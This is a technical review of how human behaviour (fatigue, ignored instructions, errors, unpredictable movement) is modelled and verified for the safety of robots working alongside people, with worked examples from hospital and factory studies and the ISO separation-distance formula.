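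The researchers compared three cases, one without a detector and two with detectors of different accuracy. Without a detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. An ordinary detector, which notices a person 40% of the time in the green zone and 70% in the yellow, cut the risk by a factor of ten. A detector that is right 99% of the time in both zones cut it by a factor of a hundred. They equate these reductions with safety integrity levels 1 and 2, which industry uses to grade protective systems. Greater awareness also reduced the risk, but not enough to make it acceptable without a good detector.

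This serves the study's purpose, which is to help decide whether to spend money on cameras or on warning signs, but the size of the benefit comes mostly from the assumed detection rates. A real safety grade would also depend on how the manufacturer developed and tested the detector, and the 99% detection rate at night, in a plastic tunnel full of plants, would need to be measured.

### Has anyone certified a robot this way?

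None of these studies reports a certificate based on a formal model of a worker. The Milan group came closest to factory use. It demonstrated its first 2019 case, in which a robot loads parts for carving, in a controlled setting and then in a real factory run with the same robot. But the group describes SAFER-HRC as a way to help the human assessor, who still has to confirm every protective measure.

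Gleirscher and Calinescu suggest that their results could serve as evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They also wrote *Verification of deciding requirements*, a guide for engineers who want to assure such controllers, but regulators don't have to accept its advice.

A company could have tried this without reporting it, because manufacturers of most machinery in Europe declare conformity themselves and can keep a proof of this kind in their files. Formal methods do reach robot firms in other forms. FBK, an Italian research foundation, has worked with the automation company Robotizr to verify programs that factory staff assemble from visual blocks on a tablet. This service is easier to sell than a model of the staff, because the company already has the program and nobody has to agree on how often a worker walks into the robot's cell.

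## Can tiredness, distraction and disobedience be given probabilities?

The factory models either gave workers' mistakes no probabilities or used placeholder values. That may be enough for deciding where a robot cell needs protection. But a hospital manager who wants a robot to guide patients to their appointments will ask how often the trip succeeds, which depends on how quickly patients tire and how well they follow instructions. Livia Lestingi, Marcello Bersani and Matteo Rossi at the Politecnico di Milano, with Mehrnoosh Askarpour, began publishing models for estimating this in 2020. Askarpour and Rossi had also worked on SAFER-HRC.

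*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) starts with one patient who follows a robot along an endless hallway. The robot starts and stops at random, without responding to the patient. The chance that the patient passes out while the robot is moving is negligible for the first five minutes and rises above 90% after two hours. The scenario is unrealistic for a hospital, but the result supports using a controller that monitors fatigue and lets people rest.

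A second paper from the same year added a controller and turned the model into a framework. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, intended it for people who plan a hospital's work and may know little about robotics or formal methods. The user describes the floor plan, the robot, the people and a mission, which is a list of services in order. Software then generates the formal model, and the tool UPPAAL estimates by statistical model checking the probability of

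F[0,τ] (mission complete)

In words, the robot completes every service within τ seconds. Each service follows one of a few standard patterns. In the original three, the person follows the robot, leads it, or waits for it to fetch something. The group later added a race for an item, a person helping the robot (for example by opening a door), and close work such as giving medication. Lestingi and colleagues could express 24 of 27 suitable scenarios from the literature in this form. They had already excluded robots that only provide information, such as medication reminders, so the reminder robot in this report's examples is outside the framework's scope.

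### From a thermostat to a patient

The formal model is a network of stochastic hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has states, called locations, and quantities that change continuously according to a differential equation for each location. In a stochastic one, some steps and numbers are random.

The standard example is a heated room. Let T be the room's temperature above that outdoors. The equations are

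- heating off: dT/dt = −T/R
- heating on: dT/dt = θ − T/R

where R describes how well the room holds its heat and θ is the strength of the heating. Suppose that R is 5 hours and the room is 10 degrees warmer than outdoors (invented figures). With the heating off, the room loses 2 degrees an hour. With θ at 4 degrees an hour, it gains 2. A second automaton, the thermostat, turns the heating on when T falls to a lower limit and off when T rises to an upper one. The two automata change location together by means of a shared signal, known as a channel.

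There are three sources of randomness. When the heating comes on, a window is open or closed with fixed probabilities. The tool then draws θ from a normal distribution whose average depends on whether the window is open. Waiting times can also be random, with a uniform distribution if the wait has an upper limit and an exponential distribution if it has none.

The human model has the same parts:

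| Part | Heated room | Patient following a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Cooling, heating quickly, heating slowly | Standing, walking, collapsed |
| Continuous quantity | Temperature | Fatigue |
| Random number in its equation | Strength of the heating | Rate of tiring or recovering |
| Signals from another automaton | The thermostat's "on" and "off" | The controller's "start" and "stop" |
| Random choice of transition | Window open or closed | Patient heeds or ignores the signal |

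An exhaustive search of such a model would be very hard because fatigue can take any value between its limits. The group chose statistical model checking because it uses simulations, which only require solving the equations along one run at a time.

### How quickly does a patient tire?

Fatigue, F, runs from 0 for a fully rested person to 1 for an exhausted one. It represents only muscular fatigue, and the formula comes from earlier research on work and rest by Konz. If a spell of walking or resting begins at fatigue F₀, then after t seconds

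- walking: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)
- resting: F(t) = F₀e^(−ρt)

where λ is the rate of tiring and ρ the rate of recovery. The first 2020 paper set both to 0.005 per second. At those rates, a rested patient who walks for five minutes reaches a fatigue of 0.78. Two minutes of rest bring it down to 0.43, and another five-minute walk raises it to 0.87. The second walk ends worse than the first because the patient had not fully recovered.

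The automaton needs the rate at which fatigue changes. Differentiating the formulas gives

- walking: dF/dt = λ(1 − F₀)e^(−λt) = λ(1 − F)
- resting: dF/dt = −ρF₀e^(−ρt) = −ρF

A walking patient therefore loses a fixed share of their remaining strength each second. Both of the group's 2023 papers print the walking equation as λF₀e^(−λt), with F₀ in place of 1 − F₀. Under that equation, a fully rested patient would never get tired. The mistake probably did not affect the published fatigue estimates, because they come from a separate counter that the model updates at each sensor reading, and Lestingi and colleagues give the correct rule for that counter.

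The formula also never quite reaches 1. At a rate of 0.005, fatigue is 0.989 after fifteen minutes of walking, a point the first paper describes as full exhaustion. Whether a simulated patient collapses must therefore depend on rounding or on a tolerance in the software. A mission fails as soon as anyone's fatigue reaches 1, so this tolerance should be an explicit choice.

The user selects a fatigue profile for each person, such as "young and sick" or "elderly and healthy". Each time the person starts walking or resting, the tool draws a new rate from that profile's normal distribution. The group cites experiments in which rates varied both between people and between one person's successive efforts. However, because the tool redraws the rate every time, a patient who tires unusually fast on the first walk is no more likely than others with the same profile to do so on the second. Over four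 walks, the spread in patients' average rates is half what it would be if each patient kept one rate. If most of the real variation is between people, the model will underestimate how many patients struggle all day. Treating each missed tablet as independent of the others causes the same kind of error.

### Five departures from the plan

The people modelled in the 2020 framework could already ignore an instruction or start and stop on their own. In the 2023 study of human errors, Lestingi and colleagues defined five "add-ons", small pieces of automaton that a modeller can insert into any suitable interaction pattern.

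The first, Heed/Ignore, applies whenever the controller gives an instruction. The person obeys with probability p and otherwise carries on as before. The controller repeats the instruction at regular intervals, so the probability of k refusals in a row is

(1 − p)^k

If a person obeys each request with probability p = 0.7, the probability of three refusals in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%, as in the reminder example. The probability of k refusals in a row shrinks to zero as k grows only if p is above zero. The paper gives the condition as p < 1, which is a slip, since p = 0 meets that condition but describes a person who always refuses.

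When refusals are independent and the robot repeats its instruction often, a refusal does little harm. A person who complies with each instruction with probability p refuses (1 − p)/p times on average before complying. At p = 0.7, with an instruction every two seconds (an invented interval), the average delay is under a second. But if one patient in ten cannot hear the robot at all, repetition cannot raise the success rate across patients above 90%.

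Under Free Will, the person starts or stops without an instruction. The tool draws a number between zero and a maximum at regular intervals, and the person acts if the number reaches a threshold. A threshold of 95 out of 100 gives a 5% chance per draw. With one draw a second, the chance of at least one unprompted action in a minute is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. With one draw every ten seconds, it is 26%. The probability per draw can't be interpreted without the interval, so anyone who measures it in real people has to record both.

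Timer Expired covers tasks that the person controls, such as leading the robot to a cupboard. The robot gives up if the person takes longer than

(distance / walking speed) × (1 + δ)

where δ is the allowance for delay. For a walk of 28 metres at 1.4 metres per second, an allowance of 0.5 gives the person 30 seconds.

Safety Violation begins when the person and the robot are too close and the controller tells the person to move more cautiously. The person may return to normal speed too early, and the chance that this happens within t seconds is 1 − e^(−λ_safe t), where a higher λ_safe means a less careful person. Critical Status represents fainting or a similar emergency. It becomes more likely as fatigue rises, and it ends the mission. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that Critical Status is more an accident than an error.

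Together, the add-ons produce six of Hollnagel's eight phenotypes. Ignoring an instruction once causes a delay. A person who sets off too early commits a premature action, or a reversal if they start before the robot does. Stopping halfway and then continuing is an insertion, and failing to finish in time is an omission. Fainting is an intrusion, which the group defines as an unplanned action that makes the goal unreachable. The other two don't fit the actions in the model. Repetition is impossible because someone who is already walking cannot start walking again, and replacement would need two different actions that serve the same purpose.

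The figure of six phenotypes out of eight overstates the coverage, because a phenotype counts as covered if a single example of it can occur. None of the add-ons sends a patient to the wrong room, an obvious risk in a hospital.

### Three hospital missions

To see how much these errors matter, Lestingi and colleagues gave each add-on three levels of likelihood (ordinary, critical and not significant) and combined these into nine profiles. In the Normal profile, every error has its ordinary likelihood. The Critical profile raises the chance of a medical emergency, Inattentive the chance of ignoring instructions, and Inexperienced the chance of a safety violation. Busy raises the chances of unprompted actions and of running out of time. The other four profiles are the favourable opposites of these. The researchers first estimated each mission's chance of success with everyone Normal, then changed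 one person's profile at a time.

| Mission | Time limit | Success, everyone Normal | Number of estimates | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, one doctor | 700 s | about 80% | 9 | 67 minutes |
| Two patients, two doctors | 1,500 s | about 80% | 17 | 134 minutes |
| Ward emergency | 600 s | about 90% | 13 | 105 minutes |

Each estimate has a margin of error of 0.05, or five percentage points, and took about eight minutes on a four-core computer.

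In the first mission, the robot leads a patient to the waiting room, accompanies the doctor to fetch instruments, and then brings the patient to the treatment room. The chance of success fell to about 25% when the patient had the Critical profile and to about 55% when the patient was Inattentive. A Busy doctor also caused a large drop. An Inexperienced doctor made no difference, because a doctor who leads the robot is rarely close enough to it to be in danger. Doctors walk at about 1.4 metres per second, while the robot's top speed is 0.26 metres per second.

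In the second mission, a Critical profile for the elderly patient cut the chance of success to just over 10%, compared with about 25% for the younger patient. A Busy doctor greatly reduced the chance of success when leading the robot, but had very little effect when waiting for a delivery. Success was then about 75%, which is not clearly different from the 80% baseline given the margin of error.

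The emergency mission includes a doctor who gives medication with the robot's help. Inexperience was even more damaging here than being busy, because the doctor and the robot work side by side. A second doctor races the robot to a cupboard for a medical kit. That doctor's profile hardly mattered, because the robot gets there first if the doctor is slow.

The baselines of 80% and 90% depend heavily on the time limits, which the researchers set so that practically every run would succeed if people made no errors. With slightly longer limits, the same people and robot would have scored higher. In the group's other 2023 paper, Lestingi and colleagues calculated that a short walk behind the robot had an 81% chance of success within 50 seconds but only 43% within 40.

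The success rate also doesn't show how serious a problem was. An Inattentive patient who arrives late counts against the mission as much as a Critical one who faints in the corridor. A hospital would also need the probability of outright failure, which the framework can calculate separately. Only an empty battery or a person's collapse counts as failure in that calculation.

Changing one profile at a time also leaves out combinations, such as an Inattentive patient with a Busy doctor. The four people in the second mission could each have one of five profiles, which makes 625 combinations. Checking them all at eight minutes each would take about three and a half days. That is feasible for a hospital that plans to use the robot for years, but too slow for a designer who wants to try several plans in an afternoon.

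### What can arbitrary numbers show?

Lestingi and colleagues chose the values behind "ordinary" and "critical" arbitrarily, because they had no suitable data on human behaviour. They argue that this lack of data has limited consequences because they wanted to illustrate how errors change the analysis of a design, not to predict results in a real hospital. They also say that the model's accuracy for real people remains an open question.

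The defence works for a demonstration of the method, but it limits what we can conclude from the figures. For example, the drop to 25% for a Critical patient and 55% for an Inattentive one does not show that medical emergencies are a bigger threat than inattention. Someone chose the probability of each error at its "critical" level, and different choices could reverse the order.

Comparisons that keep the human values the same are more informative. The Busy profile had the same settings for the doctor who led the robot and the doctor who waited for it, so the difference between them comes from their tasks. It makes sense for a hospital to concentrate on the task of leading the robot, or to give it to someone with more time. The finding that the second doctor in the race hardly matters also follows from the structure of the mission, and would probably hold if the numbers changed.

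The framework can also rank alternative plans. In one redesign, the robot took the patient straight to the examination room instead of to the waiting room first, and the patient's expected peak fatigue fell from 27% to 10%. In another, a frail patient got a longer rest between two walks, and the expected peak fell from 60% to 38%. Walking less and resting longer reduce fatigue at any positive rates of fatigue and recovery, but the size of the reduction depends on those rates. A manager might need to know the size before deciding whether the change is worth making.

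Other rankings can reverse when the assumed probabilities change. Suppose plan A works only if the patient heeds two separate instructions in time, while plan B requires one long walk that 85% of patients complete. If patients heed 95% of instructions, independently, plan A succeeds 90% of the time and is better, but if they heed 90%, it succeeds 81% of the time and is worse. The plans are equally likely to succeed when patients heed √0.85, or about 92%, of instructions. A designer without data can still calculate this break-even point and then consider whether real patients are likely to be above or below it. A small trial may be enough to find out, unless the true rate is close to 92%.

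The framework cannot show that a robot meets a target such as "95% of patients arrive on time" if the values are arbitrary. More simulated runs would not help, because they reduce only the sampling error.

Two simplifications limit even the comparisons. Tiredness raises the chance of a medical emergency in the model, but it doesn't make people more likely to ignore instructions or lose track of a task. Lestingi and colleagues cite evidence that fatigue affects human reliability and plan to add this effect. Until then, the model cannot show errors becoming more frequent towards the end of a long shift. The analysis also treats every apparent departure from the plan as a human error, never as a faulty sensor reading. If the positioning system briefly loses a patient, a real controller may respond as if the patient had wandered off.

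### Tests with a real robot and virtual people

A model can also be wrong about the robot, and this is easier to test. *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn the automata into working programs. Each location, transition and equation in an automaton has a counterpart in the code. Signals between automata become messages in ROS, a widely used set of software tools for robots. The same controller can then run a real robot or a simulated one. The translation rules apply only to deterministic automata, such as those for the controller and the battery. Human choices and network delays need no translation, because they occur on their own when the system runs.

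In the 2021 experiments, users steered a virtual person who interacted with a simulated robot. The researchers point out that one successful run cannot confirm a predicted success rate of 90%, but a failure may reveal a serious oversight in the model.

For the larger test, the 2023 comparison with a real robot and virtual people, Lestingi and colleagues sent a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, along the corridors of a university building 337 times. The runs took about 64 hours, including time to reset and recharge the robot. The table compares some of the predictions with the results.

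| Task | Time limit | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person follows robot | 50 s | 81% | 80% |
| Person follows robot | 40 s | 43% | 50% |
| Person follows robot | 34 s | 24% | 25% |
| Person leads robot | 42 s | 83% | 84% |
| Person leads robot | 35 s | 41% | 40% |
| Robot's battery almost empty | 150 s | 0% | 0% |

The largest gap, between 43% and 50%, could easily be due to chance, because the observed figure has a margin of ten points. The rows for each task come from the same runs, so they are not separate tests. For example, the researchers made 110 runs with a person following the robot and counted how many finished within each limit. In the last row, the robot had enough charge for two and a half minutes but needed three and a half to reach its charger, so the model correctly predicted that it would never get there.

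These are good results for the models of the robot, its battery and its messages. But the programs that moved the virtual person came from the same automata as the predictions, so the close match is partly a comparison of the model with itself. The rates of tiring, however, came from public recordings of muscle activity. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that the match does not prove the human model accurate.

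The researchers also tried three longer missions with doctors and patients, but ran each only five times. In one, the model predicted a success rate of 71%, and three of the five runs succeeded (60%). Five runs can reveal only large errors in the model's predictions. For another mission, the paper reports a success rate of 50%, which is impossible with five runs, so either that figure or the number of runs must be wrong.

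In 2023 the group left experiments with real people to future work and planned to refine the human model automatically from recorded runs. The experiments should record whether refusals cluster together and become more common as the patient tires.

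## Can the human model be learned from data?

The Milan group chose its error probabilities by hand, and the Liverpool group took a list of activities, but no probabilities, from the Robot House sensor logs. Other researchers have fitted more of the human model to recordings, including people's preferences, the probabilities of their actions and the model's states. The fitted model must be in a form that a model checker accepts. Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi, in *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, note that deep neural networks could also learn about human actions, but that their output is hard to interpret and does not strictly fit formal verification.

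### Preferences inferred from footsteps

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour and estimates the rewards that would explain it. If people walk around every obstacle but rarely go out of their way to pick up litter, the method gives more weight to avoiding obstacles than to collecting litter.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, turned a model of this kind into a Markov decision process. They took it from earlier research by Rothkopf, Ballard and others on people walking along a simulated pavement. The walker has three aims: to follow the path, avoid obstacles and collect litter. For each aim, a table gives the value of stepping left, straight ahead or right, depending on the distance and direction of the nearest relevant object. Inverse reinforcement learning supplies a weight for each aim, and the weighted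 values add up to a score V for each step. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(step) = e^(V(step)/τ) / (sum of e^(V/τ) over all three steps)

The "temperature" τ sets how much the walker's choices vary. In one of the paper's examples, the scores are about 0.54 for left, 0.66 for straight ahead and 0.30 for right. The walker goes straight ahead 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.075 and 44% of the time at 0.5.

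The model considers only the nearest obstacle, but in this example two are tied for nearest. Using one rather than the other raises the chance of going straight ahead at the lower temperature from 83% to 99%. Junges and colleagues leave this choice nondeterministic, so the model checker examines both possibilities.

They first checked the walker alone, on a grid of about 20 by 20 squares with 3.2 million states. At low temperatures most walkers reached the other side, but most needed more than 30 steps, which suggests that they wander. The tables reward the walker for reaching points along the path but don't penalize it for going in circles. In many cases the walker was also quite likely to leave the grid, because the tables don't account for its edge. Some table entries were unexpected outliers. An engineer looking only at the tables could easily have missed these faults in the learned model.

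The researchers then added a robot that can turn or move forward, and used PRISM-games, a version of PRISM, to find its best route. The calculation was a game in which the robot chooses its moves and an opponent settles the ties in the human model. Even for an 8-by-8 grid, the model had 16 million states and took about 20 hours to build and three more to analyse. An 11-by-11 grid took 198 hours to build. When the researchers settled the ties in the robot's favour instead, the larger model took 19 seconds to build, and 40 minutes of calculation produced a usable plan. However, the success rate calculated for such a plan is no longer a worst-case figure.

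Junges and colleagues had no data on how people walk near a robot. They tried one version of their model in which the walker ignores the robot and another in which the walker avoids it as if it were a fixed obstacle. They did not test the resulting routes with real people.

### Learning the states from recorded runs

The Milan group's method also learns which states the human model needs. Lestingi's *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* describes how the group records missions, learns a new human model from them and repeats the verification.

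The algorithm, L∗SHA, extends L∗, which Angluin published in 1987 for simple automata without probabilities or continuous quantities. It has two parts. The "learner" holds a draft of the automaton, and the "teacher" holds the recorded runs, each with a sequence of actions and a fatigue curve. The algorithm uses four kinds of query. The teacher sends the refinement query to the system that produces the runs, and the learner sends the other three to the teacher:

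- Model fitting: which equation, from a fixed set, best matches the fatigue curve after a given sequence of actions?
- Hypothesis testing: do the measured rates of tiring or recovery match a distribution already in the draft?
- Refinement: can the system supply more runs with this sequence, if there are too few to decide?
- Counterexample: does any recorded run contradict the draft?

Suppose the draft model contains only standing and walking, and some recorded patients sit down. Their fatigue falls along the same kind of curve as when they stand, so the learner keeps the same equation. But they recover faster, and a statistical test shows that their recovery rates do not match the distribution for standing. The learner therefore adds a state for sitting, with its own distribution. It repeats the process until the draft is consistent with every recorded run.

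Lestingi and colleagues trained the algorithm on 5,407 simulated runs of one mission. In 37 minutes, it expanded the human model from two states to ten, including running, carrying a load and standing in an uncomfortable environment. The group then used the new model to predict the success of five other missions and compared the predictions with 500 runs. The table gives the results for the longest time limit in each mission.

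| Mission | Hand-written model | Learned model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, one patient (first) | 95% | 79% | 74% |
| One doctor, one patient (second) | 95% | 75% | 81% |
| Two doctors, two patients | 94% | 74% | 80% |
| Two robots, first doctor wins a race | 95% | 85% | 89% |
| Two robots, second doctor wins a race | 91% | 81% | 80% |

Across the 18 combinations of mission and time limit, the average error fell from about nine percentage points to three. The hand-written model was too optimistic in 17 of the 18. People who run or carry loads get tired sooner, and the robot's controller then makes them rest, which delays the mission.

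This is good evidence that a model learned from one mission can work for others, but weaker evidence about real people. Programs controlled the virtual people in the training runs, so the algorithm mostly recovered behaviour that the researchers had put into the simulator. In the tests, a real user chose the virtual people's actions and the fatigue signals came from physical trials, but the researchers deliberately kept the conditions comparable with the training. Collecting as many runs in a real building would take 21 days around the clock, or about 64 eight-hour working days.

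The algorithm also separates states only by their effect on fatigue. It would not distinguish a patient who walks to the wrong room from one who walks to the right room, because both tire in the same way. It can discover that doctors sometimes run, but not how often, so the modeller still has to set the probability of each action. The group planned to extend the algorithm to learn these probabilities. For models without continuous quantities, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) had already extended L∗ to estimate probabilities from sampled runs, in *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*.

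Automata learning could also reduce the work of translating cognitive models by hand. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) applies L∗ to a driver simulated in ACT-R. The program varies inputs such as the gap to the car in front, records the driver's acceleration and the rules that produced it, and builds a small automaton. The automaton can only be as realistic as the ACT-R driver, since no real driver took part in the learning.

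### How sure is the estimate?

Even a probability measured in real people has a margin of error. Suppose that a resident heeds 14 of 20 reminders (an invented figure). The best estimate is 0.70, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. At the lower end, 14 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, the same is true of 14 or fewer. If the reminders are independent, the chance that the resident takes the tablet within three reminders lies between

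- 1 − (1 − 0.457)³ = 84.0%
- 1 − (1 − 0.881)³ = 99.8%

Twenty reminders are too few to tell whether a requirement of 95% is satisfied. The single estimate of 0.70 gives 97.3%, but the lower end of the interval is below 95%. If the resident continued to heed 70% of reminders, the designer would need about 200 before the lower end reached 95%.

An interval Markov decision process, one of the robust models that Suilen and colleagues survey, sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each transition. The model checkers PRISM and Storm can solve such models efficiently, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026).

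Using a separate interval for every transition can make the result very cautious. Suppose the resident heeds 14 of 20 first reminders, four of the six second reminders that follow, and one of the two third reminders. With a separate 95% interval for each, the lowest chance of success is 58%. To be 95% confident in all three intervals at once, the designer would have to make them even wider. Pooling the data gives 19 successes in 28 reminders and a lowest chance of about 86%. But pooling assumes that a resident who has just ignored a reminder is as likely as ever to heed the next one. The medicine records give reason to doubt this assumption.

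*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends pooling to probabilities that are related but not equal. In its example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through varies with the rover's position but always depends on the same two channels, so data from one position narrow the range of possible values at others. This gave substantially tighter results than learning a separate interval for each probability. The method requires the modeller to know how the probabilities are related, which is harder for people than for satellite channels.

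### Attentive and distracted drivers

In 2014, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues at Berkeley applied this idea to people in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*. They recorded drivers in a car simulator while a phone app prompted them to answer calls and texts and a camera tracked their posture. Software grouped moments with similar posture and road ahead, then used the steering recorded in each group to predict the car's possible paths over the next 1.2 seconds. If 10% of a group's predicted paths left the road, for example, the model estimated a 10% chance of leaving the road.

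The researchers combined these groups into a model of a road with two bends and put an interval around each probability, which made the model a convex Markov chain. "Convex" means that any mixture of two allowed sets of probabilities is also allowed, and intervals are the simplest case. The researchers also tried likelihood sets, which contain all probabilities that explain the data well enough.

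Sadigh and colleagues report results for three drivers. For each one, the model gave a higher risk of leaving the road when the driver was distracted. An obstacle on the road also increased the risk. One driver often ended up in the left lane, and another hardly braked. Models without ranges gave a much lower risk, which the researchers consider too optimistic. They found intervals too cautious and preferred likelihood sets as a compromise.

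However, the researchers use "95% confidence level" in an unusual sense. Their interval for an estimate p runs from 0.95p to 1.05p, however many observations there are. The resident's 0.70 would get a range of 0.665 to 0.735 whether it came from 20 reminders or 2,000, and an event that never occurred in the recordings would get a range containing only zero. For likelihood sets, the printed formula is also reversed, so "95%" produces what statisticians would normally call a 5% confidence region. Their graph is consistent with this, since the worst-case risk falls as the "confidence level" rises. The comparison between attentive and distracted driving may well still hold, because the researchers treated both in the same way, but the worst-case figures are much less cautious than they seem.

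### What recordings leave open

Dangerous acts are often too rare to appear in the data. If a resident never takes an unprompted tablet in 100 recorded evenings, the 95% confidence interval for the probability still extends to 3.6%, or about 13 evenings a year. If the resident had no visitors on the recorded evenings, the data don't show how the resident behaves with one. In such cases, Schnitzer and colleagues let the probability range from 0 to 1. This assumes nothing the data don't support, but it may make the worst case too poor to be useful.

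*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate how often rare events happen. The usual Bayesian method combines the data with a prior, a full description of what the analyst believed beforehand. When an event has never happened, the estimate depends heavily on that prior. The paper's method needs only a few statements, such as "we are 90% sure that this happens less than once in 1,000 hours", and calculates the range of estimates over every prior that fits them. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a mission for an underwater robot. It could also apply to people, but someone would have to justify the confidence level in each statement about their behaviour.

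Some methods remove unusual behaviour on purpose. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) looks for a compact set of likely driving paths and rejects outliers. *Act Natural!* (2024) builds its sets from data assumed to show "well-behaved" drivers. This makes sense for predicting or imitating normal driving, but a safety check must also cover unusual behaviour.

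*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) instead trains simulated pedestrians by reinforcement learning, with human-like limits on what they can perceive, think and do. They reproduce many findings about how people cross roads, including hesitation and sudden changes of speed. Such a model can generate dangerous situations that nobody has recorded, but without recordings it is hard to check whether people would behave that way.

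The people in the recordings may also differ from those who will use the robot. If 20 residents each got one reminder, and 14 heeded it while the other six cannot hear the robot, even the calculated minimum of 84% is too high. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) acknowledges this kind of limitation. Its modeled pedestrian represents a broad range of people, has no individual preferences, and makes each decision to cross as if for the first time.

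People may also change their behaviour once the robot is there, so recordings made without it can give a wrong picture of how they will act. *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Wu, Hu and Lin, 2017) models how a worker's trust and fatigue change with the robot's performance. It proves that, with enough samples, a plan based on the learned model comes as close as required to the best possible plan. The proof assumes that the model has the right states, and trust cannot be observed directly. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats trust as a hidden quantity, and reports a test of its planner with 21 people on a driving simulator.

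### Predictions that become less certain

A robot can also respond to a poor prediction while it is operating. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the same softmax formula as the pavement study, with β in place of 1/τ. A high β means the person almost always takes the best step towards a known goal. At zero, every step is equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as confidence in the model, although researchers often call it the person's rationality. Someone who walks around a puddle is behaving sensibly, even if it isn't on the robot's map.

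After each step, the robot updates the probability b of each possible β by Bayes' rule:

new b(β) ∝ P(observed step, given β) × old b(β)

Suppose a step towards the goal has a value of 0, a sideways step −1 and a step away −2 (all invented values), and β is equally likely to be 10 or 0.05. A sideways step then has a probability of 0.005% if β is 10 and 33% if β is 0.05. After the person takes one sideways step, the probability that β is 10 drops from 50% to about 0.01%, and the predicted positions spread out in all directions. The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, so its confidence can recover.

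The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive method with two fixed values of β, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was not on the robot's map, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster than the other two, which came closer to the person. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three drones kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The team also flew a real drone around a person. The recorded people could not react to the simulated drone, so the main experiments do not test its effect on them.

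The planner rejects any position with a collision probability above 1%. It estimates the collision risk of a whole path as the highest probability at any single moment, so the 1% threshold does not strictly limit the risk of a flight. If the risk is 1% at each of 20 moments, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, but the planner counts it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues admit that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

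Later systems handled changing goals and more than one person, but their calculations were so slow that they were limited to slow robots and at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with many random samples on a graphics processor. The new method is 300 times faster than equivalent methods on an ordinary processor and updates the prediction 125 times a second. Lu and colleagues demonstrated it with a real robot moving among several people. One of the planners they describe adds a large penalty when the collision probability reaches 10%, which is much looser than the earlier threshold of 1%.

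In both systems, lower confidence spreads the prediction only over movements already in the model. In Fisac and colleagues' model, the person either stands still or walks at about their recent average speed. A person who suddenly starts to run can reach places that the robot's prediction rules out, even when the robot's confidence is at its lowest.

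## Can safety be guaranteed whatever the person does?

A robot doesn't need to predict what a person will do if it plans for every place the person's body could reach. This approach ignores people's intentions and assumes only physical limits, such as a top speed for the hand. The safety guarantee therefore holds even if a worker stumbles, is distracted or confused, or disobeys instructions, provided that the worker's body stays within those limits.

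### The separation distance

Industry has a simple version of this idea in speed and separation monitoring, where the robot must be able to stop before the person can get to it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the minimum distance, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out term by term:

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

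- v_h(T_r + T_s) is how far the person moves, at speed v_h, while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s).
- v_r T_r is how far the robot moves, at speed v_r, before it begins to brake.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor notices it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

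In an invented example, a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. The robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.1 metres to stop. The distance is

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.79 metres

before the margins for reach and sensor error. With the margins used in the 2026 paper (0.08 metres for reach and 0.02 for each position), it grows to 0.91 metres. The person's movement makes up four fifths of the 0.79 metres, so the assumed human speed matters far more than the speed of the robot. The same paper assumes only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. In this example, that would cut 0.79 metres to 0.47.

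*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 with the older documents. The separation formula is now in Annex L of part 2, a normative annex, so a cell must follow it to comply with the standard. The limits on how hard a robot may touch a person are in Annex M, which is only informative.

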